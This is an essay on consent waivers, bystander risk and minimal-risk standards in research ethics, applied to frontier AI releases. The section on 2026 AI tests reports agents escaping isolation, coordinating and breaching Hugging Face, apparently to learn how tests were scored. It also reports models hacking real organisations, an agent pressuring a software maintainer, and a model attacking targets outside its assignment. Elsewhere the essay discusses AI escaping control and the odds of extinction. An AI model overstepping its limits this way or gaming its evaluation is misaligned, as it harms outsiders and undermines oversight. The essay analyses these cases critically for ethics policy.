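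Walen's distinction explains why we don't usually think that each person living near a hospital may veto its vaccine trials, although each faces a tiny extra chance of infection. Shah's view has trouble explaining this. But the distinction helps less with deciding how much risk is too much. Governments limit a factory's emissions even though its neighbours are not a means to making its products. If Walen is right, an AI developer needs the agreement of non-users less than that of the users it studies, and a single non-user cannot forbid a release. But it would not follow that the developer may put that person's life in serious danger.

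### Four proposals, applied to everyone

Proposals for protecting bystanders mostly involve minimising the risk, capping it, weighing it against the social value of the research, and asking bystanders for consent where researchers can identify them. These proposals were designed with a few partners or neighbours in mind, and some work much better than others when the bystanders are eight billion people.

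The duty to minimise risk is the easiest to extend to bystanders, because nobody has to know who they are. A laboratory can contain a virus without knowing who would otherwise catch it, and a developer can likewise isolate a system while testing it, or release it in stages. But even after a developer has reduced the risk as far as it can, the remaining risk may be too large.

A cap on the risk to bystanders would deal with that, and Fernandez Lynch considered two versions. The first would allow no more than minimal risk, by analogy with participants who have not consented. The second would follow negligence law, which is more flexible. It lets people impose reasonable risks on one another, depending on the value of what they are doing, whether a safer way exists, and whether the people at risk can protect themselves. She thought the choice depended on whether something special about research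 calls for stricter limits than the rest of life.

Either version could in principle protect a whole population, but a cap on each person's risk would not limit the total harm. Suppose a board lets researchers expose each bystander to a one-in-a-million chance of death. If a study has forty bystanders, it will almost certainly kill none of them. If it has eight billion, each facing a separate chance, it will kill about 8,000. If the danger is instead a single event that would kill everyone, the study will probably kill nobody but carries a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. Each person faces the same risk in all three cases. Eyal made part of this point at the workshop when he observed that the chance that someone will be harmed rises with the number of third parties. For a technology that reaches everyone, regulators would need to limit the total harm as well as each person's risk.

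Someone with the authority to do so could also weigh risk against social value for a whole population. Shah and her co-authors wanted research funding agencies to take the lead, according to UW Newsroom's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability*. The agencies would keep a national list of reviewers, including scientists, ethicists and patient representatives, and look for proposals with "substantial risk to bystanders who cannot protect themselves" or with contentious risks and highly uncertain social value. A small group from the list would then review those proposals. If the experts who fear a catastrophe are right, releasing a frontier system would seem to meet both descriptions. But a funding agency can insist on such a review because it pays for the research, and AI companies mostly get their money elsewhere.

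Jonathan Herington, a philosopher at the University of Rochester, told the OHRP workshop about further obstacles. Scientists disagree about the size of the risks and benefits, and the public disagrees about how much they matter. If a panel of experts settles these questions for everyone, it does not respect people's autonomy, and its decision lacks legitimacy unless the panel has clear political authority. Herington thought theories of justice would be more useful than the ethics of individual consent, because they address which risks a person may veto and how society should distribute the rest. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher at Rutgers, doubted that overworked review boards would handle such questions well, but could not name another institution that would.

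Asking bystanders for consent can work for a participant's wife, although asking her may reveal his diagnosis, and it is hard to say whether her refusal should keep him out of the trial. It cannot work for everyone on Earth, because somebody would refuse, and researchers could not exclude that person from a global risk without stopping the project. Herington noted that stopping also harms people, because those who would have benefited from the knowledge stay in danger. Defenders of AI can fairly say the same about the medicines it might help discover. David Resnik, a bioethicist at NIH, would limit research ethics to bystanders whom researchers can identify, since anything wider starts to look like making policy for the general public, though such policy may be what frontier AI needs.

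### Outsiders in the AI tests of 2026

AI companies test their systems for dangerous abilities partly to protect the public. In 2026 several of these tests affected outsiders who had not agreed to take part.

The largest known case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, and between 11 and 13 July some of them broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on 26 August, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation the same day. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.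 The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that the company had set up incorrectly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The tests dated back to April, so the public learned of the earliest at least three months later. Harmful code from one of the models had run on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September.

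In the third case, an agent put pressure on a real person during a run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The person was a software maintainer, one of the people who look after a program and decide which changes to accept.

None of the three testers appears to have reported approval from a research ethics board. The Common Rule probably would not have required the two American companies to get approval, because their research was not federally funded. Hugging Face also would not have counted as a human subject, because a company is not a living individual. It is less clear whether the maintainer would have counted, because a message from an agent being tested might not qualify as communication between the investigator and the maintainer. Even if it did, the maintainer would be a subject only if the investigator was gathering information about the maintainer,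 and the investigator was presumably studying the agent.

If a board had reviewed these tests, the exclusion of long-range effects should not have stopped it from considering the outsiders, because the break-ins resulted directly from the tests and not from anyone applying the results. It is less clear that anyone could have foreseen the break-ins, though an organisation that tests how well a system can hack has an obvious reason to check that the system cannot reach real targets.

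The testers can fairly argue that they were looking for dangerous behaviour so that they could deal with it before release, and that without such tests more people might meet it later. But this justifies harm to outsiders only if the tests could not have been done safely, and some can be. In September, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, in The Next Web, reported that the same UK institute had tested an OpenAI model with some of its safeguards switched off. The model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs. The whole exercise was simulated, so the institute learned this without exposing any real organisation to the attack. Simulations may miss some of what happens on real networks, but there is a strong case for trying them first. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work after the summer's incidents.

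### The Linux patches

Software maintainers had been through something similar before. In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, researchers at the University of Minnesota, wanted to know whether an attacker could slip security flaws into Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet. They used assumed names to send its maintainers a few small changes that looked like improvements but contained flaws. By their own account, they pointed out the flaws before anyone could add them to Linux. A security conference accepted their paper for 2021.

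The maintainers were angry when they found out. In April 2021, after more doubtful changes arrived from the same research group, Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, refused further contributions from the whole university. He wrote that the Linux community "does not appreciate being experimented on". Wu and Lu apologised and withdrew the paper. They said they had not asked permission because the maintainers would then have watched for the flawed changes.

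The Minnesota study was more deliberate than the AI incidents, since the researchers set out to deceive particular people, whereas the companies described their break-ins as accidents. It also did less damage, mostly wasted time and lost trust. Unlike the AI tests, it went before a university review board, but only after the experiment, because Wu and Lu had not thought they were doing human research. The board agreed that they were not, since they had studied the process for accepting changes rather than the individuals who ran it, and had collected no personal information.

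That decision is defensible under the wording of the Common Rule, though it must have seemed strange to the maintainers who had spent time reviewing the patches. It also suggests that sending AI companies to a review board would not by itself do much to protect outsiders. A board that applied the same definition to the UK agent's messages could well conclude that the maintainer who received them was not a human subject and that it had nothing to review.

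## What must a review board find before it waives consent?

In the United States, the ordinary waiver of consent comes from section 46.116(f) of the Common Rule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a review board may grant it only after making five findings about the study and recording them:

- The research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects.
- The researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver.
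- If they use information or samples that identify people, they could not practicably do the research without the identifying details.
- The waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
- Whenever appropriate, the subjects will receive additional relevant information afterwards.

The board must make every finding that applies, so a study's value can't make up for a large risk, and even a very safe study needs a reason for not asking for consent. A board that makes the same findings may instead approve an alteration, which keeps consent but lets researchers leave out some of the information participants would normally get, such as the study's real purpose.

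### A study of hip patients

Suppose a surgeon wants to know which of two standard blood thinners causes less bleeding after a hip replacement. Her hospital has used both for twenty years and has records on 30,000 patients. She proposes to read the records without contacting the patients.

The risk is small, because the patients have already had their treatment and the main danger is a leak of their medical details. Asking them all for consent looks impracticable, because many have moved, and those who went into a nursing home after a bad bleed are among the least likely to answer a letter. If the surgeon studied only the patients who replied, the more dangerous drug could look safer than it is.

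Whether she needs names depends on how the hospital keeps its files. To match pharmacy records with later admissions, she may have to see something that identifies each patient. But if a clerk can match the records and delete the names before she gets them, the board should not let her work with the names.

A waiver can affect people's rights even when the study is harmless. SACHRP's 2008 *Recommendations Regarding the Provisions for Waiver or Alteration of the Informed Consent* advise boards to check whether another law entitles people to be asked. For example, a researcher who wants twenty years of students' grades may need their written permission under a federal law on educational records. Boards should also consider whether people would feel that the waiver had violated their rights if they knew of it. Most hip patients probably would not mind a study of blood thinners, but the placenta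 has a special meaning in some cultures, so a study of placentas without consent could wrong women even if it did not injure them.

Boards do not always require researchers to tell people afterwards. UCSF's *Waiving Informed Consent* describes the practice at the University of California, San Francisco. If a board waived consent because there were too many old records, trying to contact all those patients later would generally be inappropriate. If the patients were only temporarily incapacitated, telling them later may well be right. SACHRP adds the case in which researchers learn something that matters to a patient's care. If the surgeon noticed that one model of artificial hip was failing, someone ought to tell the people who have it.

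Hospitals may ask patients for "broad consent", a general permission to store their identifiable information or samples and use them in future research. If a patient refuses, a board cannot later waive consent for storing that material or using it in such research. The rule respects the patient's refusal, but it also gives hospitals a reason not to ask, because if no one has refused, their researchers can still apply for waivers covering every patient.

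### Three related rules

Until January 2024, FDA's regulations had no waiver for low-risk studies. A trial of a drug or device needed consent unless it fell under an exception for life-threatening situations, emergency research or certain military operations. Congress authorised the new waiver in 2016, and FDA added it as 21 CFR 50.22, which adopts the Common Rule's five findings. FDA's *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (2023) explains that a study using an invasive procedure for research purposes would generally not qualify.

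Two comments to FDA objected that such waivers conflict with standards such as the Nuremberg Code and the Declaration of Helsinki. FDA replied that some important research cannot practicably be done with consent, and that protecting people's rights and informing them afterwards also shows respect for persons. This only partly answers the objection, because people still don't get to decide whether to participate.

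The Common Rule's conditions seem to have still applied in April 2026, since the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed the main ones that month.

The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) has a shorter list. Guideline 10 of its 2016 guidelines, summarised in *Revised international guidelines for ethical health-related human research*, allows an ethics committee to waive consent if the research would not be feasible without the waiver, has important social value, and poses no more than minimal risk. The American rules do not include social value among the findings required for a waiver, although a board must weigh the importance of the knowledge before it approves any study. Under European Union rules on drug trials, meeting the three CIOMS conditions is not enough for a waiver.

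Section 46.116(e) of the Common Rule allows a different waiver for studies of public benefit or service programmes. State or local officials must run the study or have the power to approve it, and researchers must be unable to do it practicably without the waiver. The board does not have to find that the risk is minimal. Under this waiver, a state could test a new way of paying unemployment benefit, even if a late payment might cause someone to lose their home, provided the board approved the study after its ordinary weighing of risks and benefits. Two national ethics commissions recommended such waivers only where nobody would lose benefits they were legally entitled to. UCSF says such waivers are "very rare" there.

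A city testing a chatbot for handling benefit claims might be able to use the public-programme waiver. An AI company releasing a model worldwide could not, because it is not studying a public programme and no state or local official has to approve the release. Still, American law sometimes allows non-emergency research above minimal risk without consent, presumably because the officials responsible for public programmes answer to voters.

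### When research is impracticable

Much of the argument over waivers is about the word "practicably". *When is it impractical to ask informed consent?* (Laurijssen, van der Graaf and colleagues, 2022) reviews the literature on this condition. Bioethicists had already given ample attention to social value and minimal risk. One commenter told FDA that some boards grant a waiver only if the research would be impossible with consent, while others accept an investigator's reluctance to ask. FDA rejected both readings, saying that the research need not be impossible with consent, but that an investigator's reluctance is not a valid reason for a waiver.

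SACHRP emphasises that the research itself must be impracticable without a waiver, not just that consent must be impracticable to obtain. The surgeon could never reach all 30,000 hip patients, but she doesn't need a waiver if 2,000 willing patients would give her an equally reliable answer. If she does need all 30,000, FDA's approach would not oblige her to ask the ones she can reach. A commenter wanted that requirement, and FDA declined to add it.

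Researchers can meet the practicability condition in several ways:

- People who agree may differ from people who don't, so that a study of volunteers gives the wrong answer.
- So many people may have died or moved that too few remain for a meaningful result.
- Explaining the study's purpose may change the behaviour that researchers want to observe.
- Contacting people may itself do harm, for example if researchers have to attach names to anonymous samples in order to ask permission.

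Cost and inconvenience alone do not justify waiving consent. Asking people nearly always takes time and money, so hardly any large study would need consent if that were reason enough. SACHRP advises boards never to waive consent for convenience, or solely to save money or time if this weakens the protection of subjects. FDA accepts "undue delay" as a reason, but only if the delay is long enough to raise scientific or ethical concerns, so how much delay is undue depends partly on the value of the research. FDA gives the example of a rare disease for which stored samples exist but the donors' current contact details do not, and collecting new samples from consenting patients would take several years.

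These reasons also suggest what evidence a board should ask for. The surgeon could estimate how many patients have moved, how many would reply, and how those who replied would differ from the rest. She could then calculate whether the remaining sample would be large enough to detect a difference between the drugs. A researcher who says that disclosure would spoil a study should be able to explain how it would change people's responses, and preferably estimate by how much.

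The impracticability condition has a weakness because researchers write their own protocols. FDA and SACHRP both ask whether requiring consent would make the study impracticable as designed. A researcher who defines her aim as "how people behave when they don't know we are watching" has ruled out consent before the board meets. SACHRP partly addresses this by suggesting that boards look for a scientific and ethical justification for not using a population that can consent. How well this works depends on whether board members are willing to question the aim itself.

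### Nine trials in Britain

*Does Waiver of Informed Consent in Low-Risk Randomised Controlled Trials Improve Research* (Watson, Alexander and colleagues, August 2026) reports how British researchers have used waivers in trials that randomise individuals outside emergencies. Watson and colleagues searched a national register of studies that share identifiable patient data without consent. Of 180 applications, nine were for such trials. Eight used a waiver and one used deferred consent, and all nine aimed to get more people screened for cancer.

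The treatments included text-message reminders, letters from a family doctor, phone calls, and a bowel-screening kit adapted for South Asian patients in Bradford. Asking for consent would have damaged these studies in two ways. People who ignore invitations to screening are unlikely to read an information sheet and sign a form, so the researchers would have lost the group they most wanted to help. A conversation about joining a screening trial is also a reminder to get screened. Watson and colleagues thought that as few as 5–15% of those approached might have agreed.

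The largest trial, in Leeds, randomised 89,917 current and former smokers to an invitation for a lung check or to ordinary care. Only people who came for the check received a full explanation of the study. The researchers excluded about 126 people (0.14% of the sample) because they had registered an objection to the study or to the use of their health data generally. Watson and colleagues took this to suggest that most patients did not actively oppose the arrangement, but cautioned that some may not have understood how to object.

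The review leaves the question in its title mostly unanswered. In one trial of cervical screening, a third of the 14,466 participants came from the most deprived fifth of areas, which is encouraging. But no trial compared a waiver with ordinary consent, three of the four with published results could not report participants' ethnicity, and none reported what patients thought of the waiver. The register also omits trials that did not share identifiable data outside the care team. Still, the interventions in this kind of trial seem modest, since the researchers were encouraging people to accept a test that the health service already recommended.

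### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The University of Zurich researchers who secretly placed AI bots in a Reddit debating forum defended themselves on grounds of practicability, telling the forum's moderators that disclosing the use of AI "would have rendered the study unfeasible", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The study was Swiss, so the Common Rule did not apply, but the case is a good test of the American conditions for waiving consent.

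The forum, r/ChangeMyView, has almost four million users, who post opinions, invite others to argue against them, and award a "delta" to replies that change their view. According to *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's summary of the study, the researchers randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of AI reply. For the first, the model saw only the post. For the second, it also received the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. For the third, the researchers used a model trained on replies that had won deltas. Software generated 16 candidate replies to each post and chose one, and a researcher checked the comments for harmful content.

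Between November 2024 and March 2025 the bots replied to 1,061 posts. They wrote 1,783 comments in all, The Decoder reported. Personalised replies won a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17%, and replies in the forum's own style 9%, against about 3% for human replies. The team noted that no user had voiced a suspicion that AI wrote the comments. These results are not very reliable, because the team dropped more than half of the posts after someone deleted them. If unconvinced people deleted their posts more often, the bots would look more persuasive than they were.

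The researchers wrote that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. However, a university spokesperson said the committee had warned that the study would be "exceptionally" challenging, and had advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, Ho (2025) reported in the Washington Post. The advice was not legally binding. The researchers informed nobody beforehand and broke the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. They apologised for breaking the rule, but said the topic was important enough to justify it.

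The moderators complained. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but at first declined to oppose publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that Reddit made formal legal demands and that the researchers decided not to publish. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reported that the university promised stricter review and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

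The practicability argument has some merit. People would surely respond differently to a comment labelled as AI, and a propagandist would not add the label. Earlier experiments had mostly used paid volunteers who knew researchers were observing them, and the Zurich team doubted those results carried over to real debates.

But the team had other options. It could have asked the moderators, who had helped other researchers and could have given permission without alerting every user. It could also have recruited forum members who agreed that some replies over the coming months might come from AI, without telling them which. These members would have been somewhat more suspicious, but to justify a waiver, the team would have had to show that their suspicion would distort the results enough to ruin the study. The moderators or members might have refused, which would have inconvenienced the researchers,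 but consent exists to give people that choice.

As the moderators pointed out, OpenAI had already tested its models' persuasiveness with a downloaded copy of the forum's data. That test could not show whether real posters would change their minds, so it answered a narrower question than the Zurich team's. Still, it suggests that a board should ask how much more researchers would learn by deceiving people. Some of the deception also had little to do with the research question. Even if the study required hiding from users that a machine was writing, it did not require the machine to claim that it had survived a rape.

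A board would also have had trouble making the finding on rights and welfare. The moderators said that actively manipulating members was "a line we cannot accept being crossed", and many users were angry, which is fairly good evidence that they felt wronged. The team planned from the start to tell the community after the experiment. That would have helped with the finding on later information, but a board has to make the other findings too.

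### Could an AI developer show that it needs a waiver?

Nobody could ask eight billion people for consent to the release of an AI system, but that does not by itself meet the practicability condition. The condition concerns the research, so a board would first ask what the developer hopes to learn and whether it could learn this from fewer people, or from volunteers.

A frontier AI company could often do its research without a waiver. If OpenAI wants to know which of two versions of ChatGPT people prefer, it can invite users to join a comparison the next time they log in, whereas the surgeon would have to trace patients who left hospital twenty years ago. Limited internal use can also expose failures, as OpenAI found with its model for long tasks.

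One reply is that a test with a thousand consenting users still endangers everyone else if the system might escape its developer's control and kill people everywhere. The developer could not get consent from everyone at risk, however small the test.

This is correct, and read literally it might satisfy the practicability condition, but it is a poor argument for a waiver. If a developer says that even a small test could kill people everywhere, the board has a strong reason to find that the risk is more than minimal, and that finding would rule out a waiver. Most of the people endangered would also not be research subjects, so a waiver would not cover them. And a small test, even if unsafe, may well be safer than a general release, because fewer people have the system and the developer can shut it down more easily.

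A better defense of wide release is that some effects appear only at scale. Rare failures are the simplest example. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerously wrong medical advice once in a million conversations. If the developer tests 10,000 conversations, it has about a 1% chance of seeing the failure. It would need to test about three million to have a 95% chance.

If 100,000 volunteers, about one in 12,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users, had 30 conversations each, they would produce three million conversations. A developer could therefore find many rare failures with people who had agreed to look for them. Volunteers would be less useful for studying misuse, because criminals are unlikely to sign up and behave as they otherwise would. Developers can pay testers to imitate criminals, but the testers may not think of everything criminals would try.

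Other effects depend on how many people use a system, so a study of volunteers scattered across the world cannot detect them. Employers may behave differently when all their competitors have AI agents, and an election may change when most of the messages voters see come from machines. For questions like these, the developer has a much stronger claim that getting consent is impracticable. The developer might still begin with one willing town or region, which raises the problem of who may agree for a group in a cluster trial.

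A board would also have to question the study's aim. Only universal use can fully answer "What happens when everyone uses this?", just as the Zurich team's question required people who did not suspect they were talking to a machine. If boards accepted every such aim, a developer could make any release impracticable to study with consent by describing the study's aim broadly enough. SACHRP's request for an ethical justification matters most in these cases. The desire to release before a competitor would not be an ethical justification, since it is mainly about cost and speed.

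The finding on identifiable information is easier for developers because they can study many failures without knowing who the user was. However, the conversations often contain names and private details.

Whether a waiver would harm people's rights and welfare depends heavily on what it covers. Many users might not mind if a company studied their conversations, with names removed, to correct mistakes. They would be much more likely to object if they learned it was exposing them to some chance of death. The FDA lets boards consider whether those affected would generally object, but it declined to require researchers to show that most would agree. That seems a reasonable way to avoid expensive surveys in research on blood thinners, but it is harder to defend when people could die because a board misjudged their wishes.

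In ordinary cases, AI companies can easily inform participants afterwards. San Francisco's reason for not contacting thousands of former patients hardly applies to a company that can email its users. The company could tell participants in an A/B test which version they had, and warn them if that version had given bad advice. People who never signed up are harder to reach, and a global catastrophe might leave few people alive to inform.

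For dangers of that size, information is useful only beforehand. One of FDA's commenters suggested that researchers who receive a waiver should still write an "as if" consent form, stating in plain language what they would have told people. FDA declined because it had no evidence that the form would add anything to the research protocol. The idea seems more promising for AI, where a release often has no such protocol. The developer would have to write down what it thinks could go wrong and how likely that is, and people who could not refuse the risk could at least read about it before the release.

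## Could the risk of frontier AI count as minimal?

The ordinary waiver of consent covers only studies with no more than minimal risk. Under section 46.102(j) of the Code of Federal Regulations, risk is minimal if the harm researchers anticipate is no more likely or severe than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations or tests.

The definition contains no numbers, and its two standards of comparison can give very different limits. Wendler (2006), in *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks*, notes that the check-ups American paediatricians recommend for healthy children consist of procedures such as measuring height and testing eyesight. The only invasive one is a heel prick at birth. Daily life includes greater risks, such as riding in cars and playing football. An AI release with any appreciable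 chance of killing people would be riskier than the check-ups, so a developer would have to rely on the comparison with daily life to call the risk minimal.

### Whose daily life?

A board using the absolute reading of the definition compares a study's risks with those that healthy people in safe surroundings face in daily life. A board using the relative reading compares them with the risks participants face in their own daily lives, so it may allow riskier research on people who already face great danger.

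The commission that wrote the Belmont Report preferred the absolute reading, at least for children. *Overcoming burdens in the regulation of clinical research in children* notes that the commission referred to risks in the lives and routine examinations "of healthy children". The Common Rule's definition doesn't specify that the people be healthy. Wendler points out that the daily-life standard would then seem to let researchers expose children in a war zone to enormous risks for other people's benefit. South Africa's Medical Research Council avoids this by referring to daily life "in a stable society".

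Some commenters on FDA's waiver rule had the same worry about dangerous regions. FDA kept the definition anyway, because it has matched the Common Rule's since 1991 and boards are used to it. Most commentators seem to favour some version of the absolute reading. Binik (2017), in *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life*, would use as the baseline the lives of children who are "not unduly burdened", roughly those with good health, play, friendships and enough to eat.

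The relative reading works especially badly for a danger everyone shares. The same chance of human extinction could count as minimal for a child in a besieged city and excessive for a child in Copenhagen, even though a single decision would impose it on both.

### Putting numbers on daily life

In 2005 Wendler and three colleagues tried to measure the risks healthy American children face in daily life. Car travel was the main risk of death, which they estimated at about 0.06 deaths per million trips for children up to 14 and 0.4 per million for those aged 15 to 19.

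Five years later, Rid, Emanuel and Wendler, in *Evaluating the Risks of Clinical Research*, turned such figures into a method. A committee lists the harms a procedure might cause and rates each on a seven-level scale, from negligible (a bruise) to catastrophic (death or severe dementia). It then estimates how likely each harm is and compares that with the chance of an equally bad harm in an acceptable everyday activity. For death, the paper uses a "riskier car trip", which kills about two people in a million.

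They tried the method on a skin-prick allergy test. In an earlier survey, only 23% of American review board chairs had called this test minimal risk for children, and 27% had placed it two categories higher. Under the method, it qualified as minimal risk because its serious reactions were rarer than comparable injuries from sport and the literature contained only one report of a death. A liver biopsy did not qualify, partly because estimates of its death rate were as high as 40 per 100,000, 200 times the figure for the car trip.

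The micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death, is a convenient unit for such comparisons. Spiegelhalter and Pearson (2010), in *Understanding uncertainty*, put the risk of death from a general anaesthetic at 10 micromorts. They also report that about 18,000 people in England and Wales died of "external causes", such as accidents and violence, in 2008. In a population of about 54 million, that is roughly one micromort per person per day.

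### SUPPORT and the problem of the baseline

A board must also decide what to compare a study's risks with. This was the main difficulty in the argument over SUPPORT, an American trial in very premature babies. These babies often need extra oxygen, but too much can blind them, and too little can cause brain damage or death. *Comparative effectiveness research* describes how researchers randomly assigned 1,316 babies to a blood-oxygen target of 85–89% or 91–95%. Doctors already used both ranges.

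The results, published in 2010, surprised many doctors. In the lower range, 19.9% of the babies died before leaving hospital, compared with 16.2% in the higher range. Among the survivors, severe eye disease was about half as common in the lower range.

Parents had consented to SUPPORT, so it did not depend on a waiver. The dispute was about what the researchers should have told the parents. In March 2013 the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) found that the consent process had broken federal rules. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) quotes OHRP's finding that researchers had failed to describe "the reasonably foreseeable risks of blindness, neurological damage and death". Forty-six leaders in bioethics and paediatrics urged OHRP to withdraw the decision, as *Informed consent, standard of care debated at OHRP meeting* (2013) reported, but OHRP stood by it.

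The trial's defenders compared it with usual care, because these babies were premature and would have received oxygen anyway. Comparing them with healthy newborns would show only that babies in both groups were in terrible danger, and comparing the treatments with no oxygen would make both look lifesaving. Neither comparison would reveal much about the trial. According to *Usual Care and Informed Consent in Clinical Trials of Oxygen Management*, the defenders argued that nobody could have foreseen an added risk when every baby was treated within the usual range.

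OHRP also thought usual care mattered, but it looked at what each baby would have received outside the trial. A doctor might have aimed for 92% for a baby whom the trial put in the lower group. OHRP's draft guidance, described in Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Office for Human Research Protections Releases Draft Guidance on Disclosing Risks*, recommended telling participants about such differences. This seems right to the extent that parents care about which harm their child risks. If nobody knew which range was better overall, the babies' expected harm may not have risen, but parents could still reasonably prefer a higher chance of blindness to a higher chance of death.

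People still disagree about whether a comparison like this can be minimal risk. *Exception from Informed Consent and Waiver of Informed Consent* reports that some bioethicists think it can, if both treatments are common, neither is known to be superior, and the clinician thinks either would suit the patient. *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, the protocol of a trial that sought a waiver, distinguishes the danger patients already faced from the danger the study's procedures added. On that view, a study can be minimal risk even if its participants are at high risk and it measures serious outcomes. A developer could make the same argument by counting only the danger its system adds to a world that already contains dangerous AI systems.

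### How likely do people think a catastrophe is?

Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI vary widely, and they answer different questions. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with a strong general forecasting record. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer. Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve, but that doesn't show that they underestimated its danger.

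A 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, though now dated, shows how much wording affects estimates of AI risk. The respondents were 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. Others answered a version that specified human inability to control AI as the cause, and their median was 10%, even though the second event is a special case of the first and so cannot be more likely. The answers are evidence of serious concern, but they do not measure the risk.

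More recent statements have not produced agreement:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, told the BBC in December 2024 that he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years at 10% to 20%.
- In a survey of 111 AI experts that Severin Field published in February 2025, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals might all seek power, which is central to many arguments for the danger.
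- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in September 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.
- In October 2025 Hinton and many others signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that talk of AI threatening humanity's survival was "complete B.S." He thinks current language models will not lead to human-level intelligence and that engineers will be able to design safe systems, much as they learned to build reliable jet engines.

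The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. There are no past cases to count and no accepted theory from which to derive a figure. A forecaster's success with elections is also poor evidence of skill at predicting events that almost never happen. This is a strong objection to treating 5% as a fact, and an equally strong one to treating the probability as zero.

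These figures all predate the most capable systems of 2026, and they concern AI in general over decades. A review board would need an estimate for one release.

### What the numbers mean for one person and for everyone

Suppose a release carries a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. Each person then faces a 1-in-1,000 risk of death, or 1,000 micromorts. That is about the risk of 100 general anaesthetics, or of nearly three years of ordinary accidents and violence taken at once. It is 500 times the risk of the car trip and two and a half times the highest estimate for the liver biopsy. With about eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is eight million.

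| Chance that everyone dies | Risk to each person | Compared with the riskier car trip | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 micromorts | 5,000 times | 80 million |
| 0.1% | 1,000 micromorts | 500 times | 8 million |
| 1 in 500,000 | 2 micromorts | the same | 16,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 micromort | half | 8,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 micromorts | 1/200 | 80 |

The catastrophe would kill the system's users along with everyone else, so a board that considered only the risk to research subjects would still have to find that a 0.1% risk is far more than minimal, unless it disregarded the catastrophe as a long-range effect.

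At one in a million, each person's risk of death is half that of the car trip, and a board could plausibly call it minimal. The expected number of deaths is still 8,000, all from a single event that would probably never happen.

The definition of minimal risk, like a cap on the risk to each bystander, does not account for how many people are exposed. In ordinary research this hardly matters. If 30,000 patients in a hospital study each faced one micromort, the chance of any death would be about 3%. Researchers could also stop the study after the first death, which is impossible if everyone dies at once. Rid and her colleagues treated likelihoods below 1 in 100 million as unlikely to matter. That seems sensible for one patient, but if everyone in the world faced a 1 in 100 million risk of death, the expected toll would be 80 deaths.

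An expected 8,000 deaths is far fewer than the more than a million road deaths the world already tolerates each year. But after road deaths, survivors can fit seat belts and change the law, while extinction would leave nobody to make such changes. It would also prevent every later generation from living. Anyone who gives weight to either point will want a much lower limit for extinction than for the same expected number of separate deaths.

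The best case for calling the risk minimal depends on reading "daily life" to mean all the dangers of a lifetime added together. At one micromort a day, a person who would otherwise live to 2100 has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying from external causes before then. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is well below that and would pass, but the AI specialists' 3% would not.

But that reading of the rule would be very permissive. It would allow a year-long drug trial that doubled each volunteer's chance of a violent or accidental death. Rid and her colleagues compared a procedure with a single activity, such as a car trip or a day's skiing. They also left open which activities are proper comparators, so the regulation does not settle the matter by itself.

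### "Each release adds only a little"

Developers can object that a board should assess one release at a time. If the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is right and that risk is spread evenly over 1,000 major releases, each release would carry 3.8 micromorts, about twice the risk of the car trip. With a few thousand releases, each would carry less risk than the car trip. Many people who fear superintelligence would agree that most chatbot updates carry almost no risk of extinction. Developers may well be right that the risk of a minor update is minimal.

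The argument is weaker for the most capable systems. Risk is unlikely to be spread evenly across releases, because a system that can carry out long plans or break into computers could do far more damage than one that is only slightly more polite than its predecessor. If most of the danger comes from a few releases, the average risk is a poor estimate of the risk from those few, and developers may not know beforehand which ones they are.

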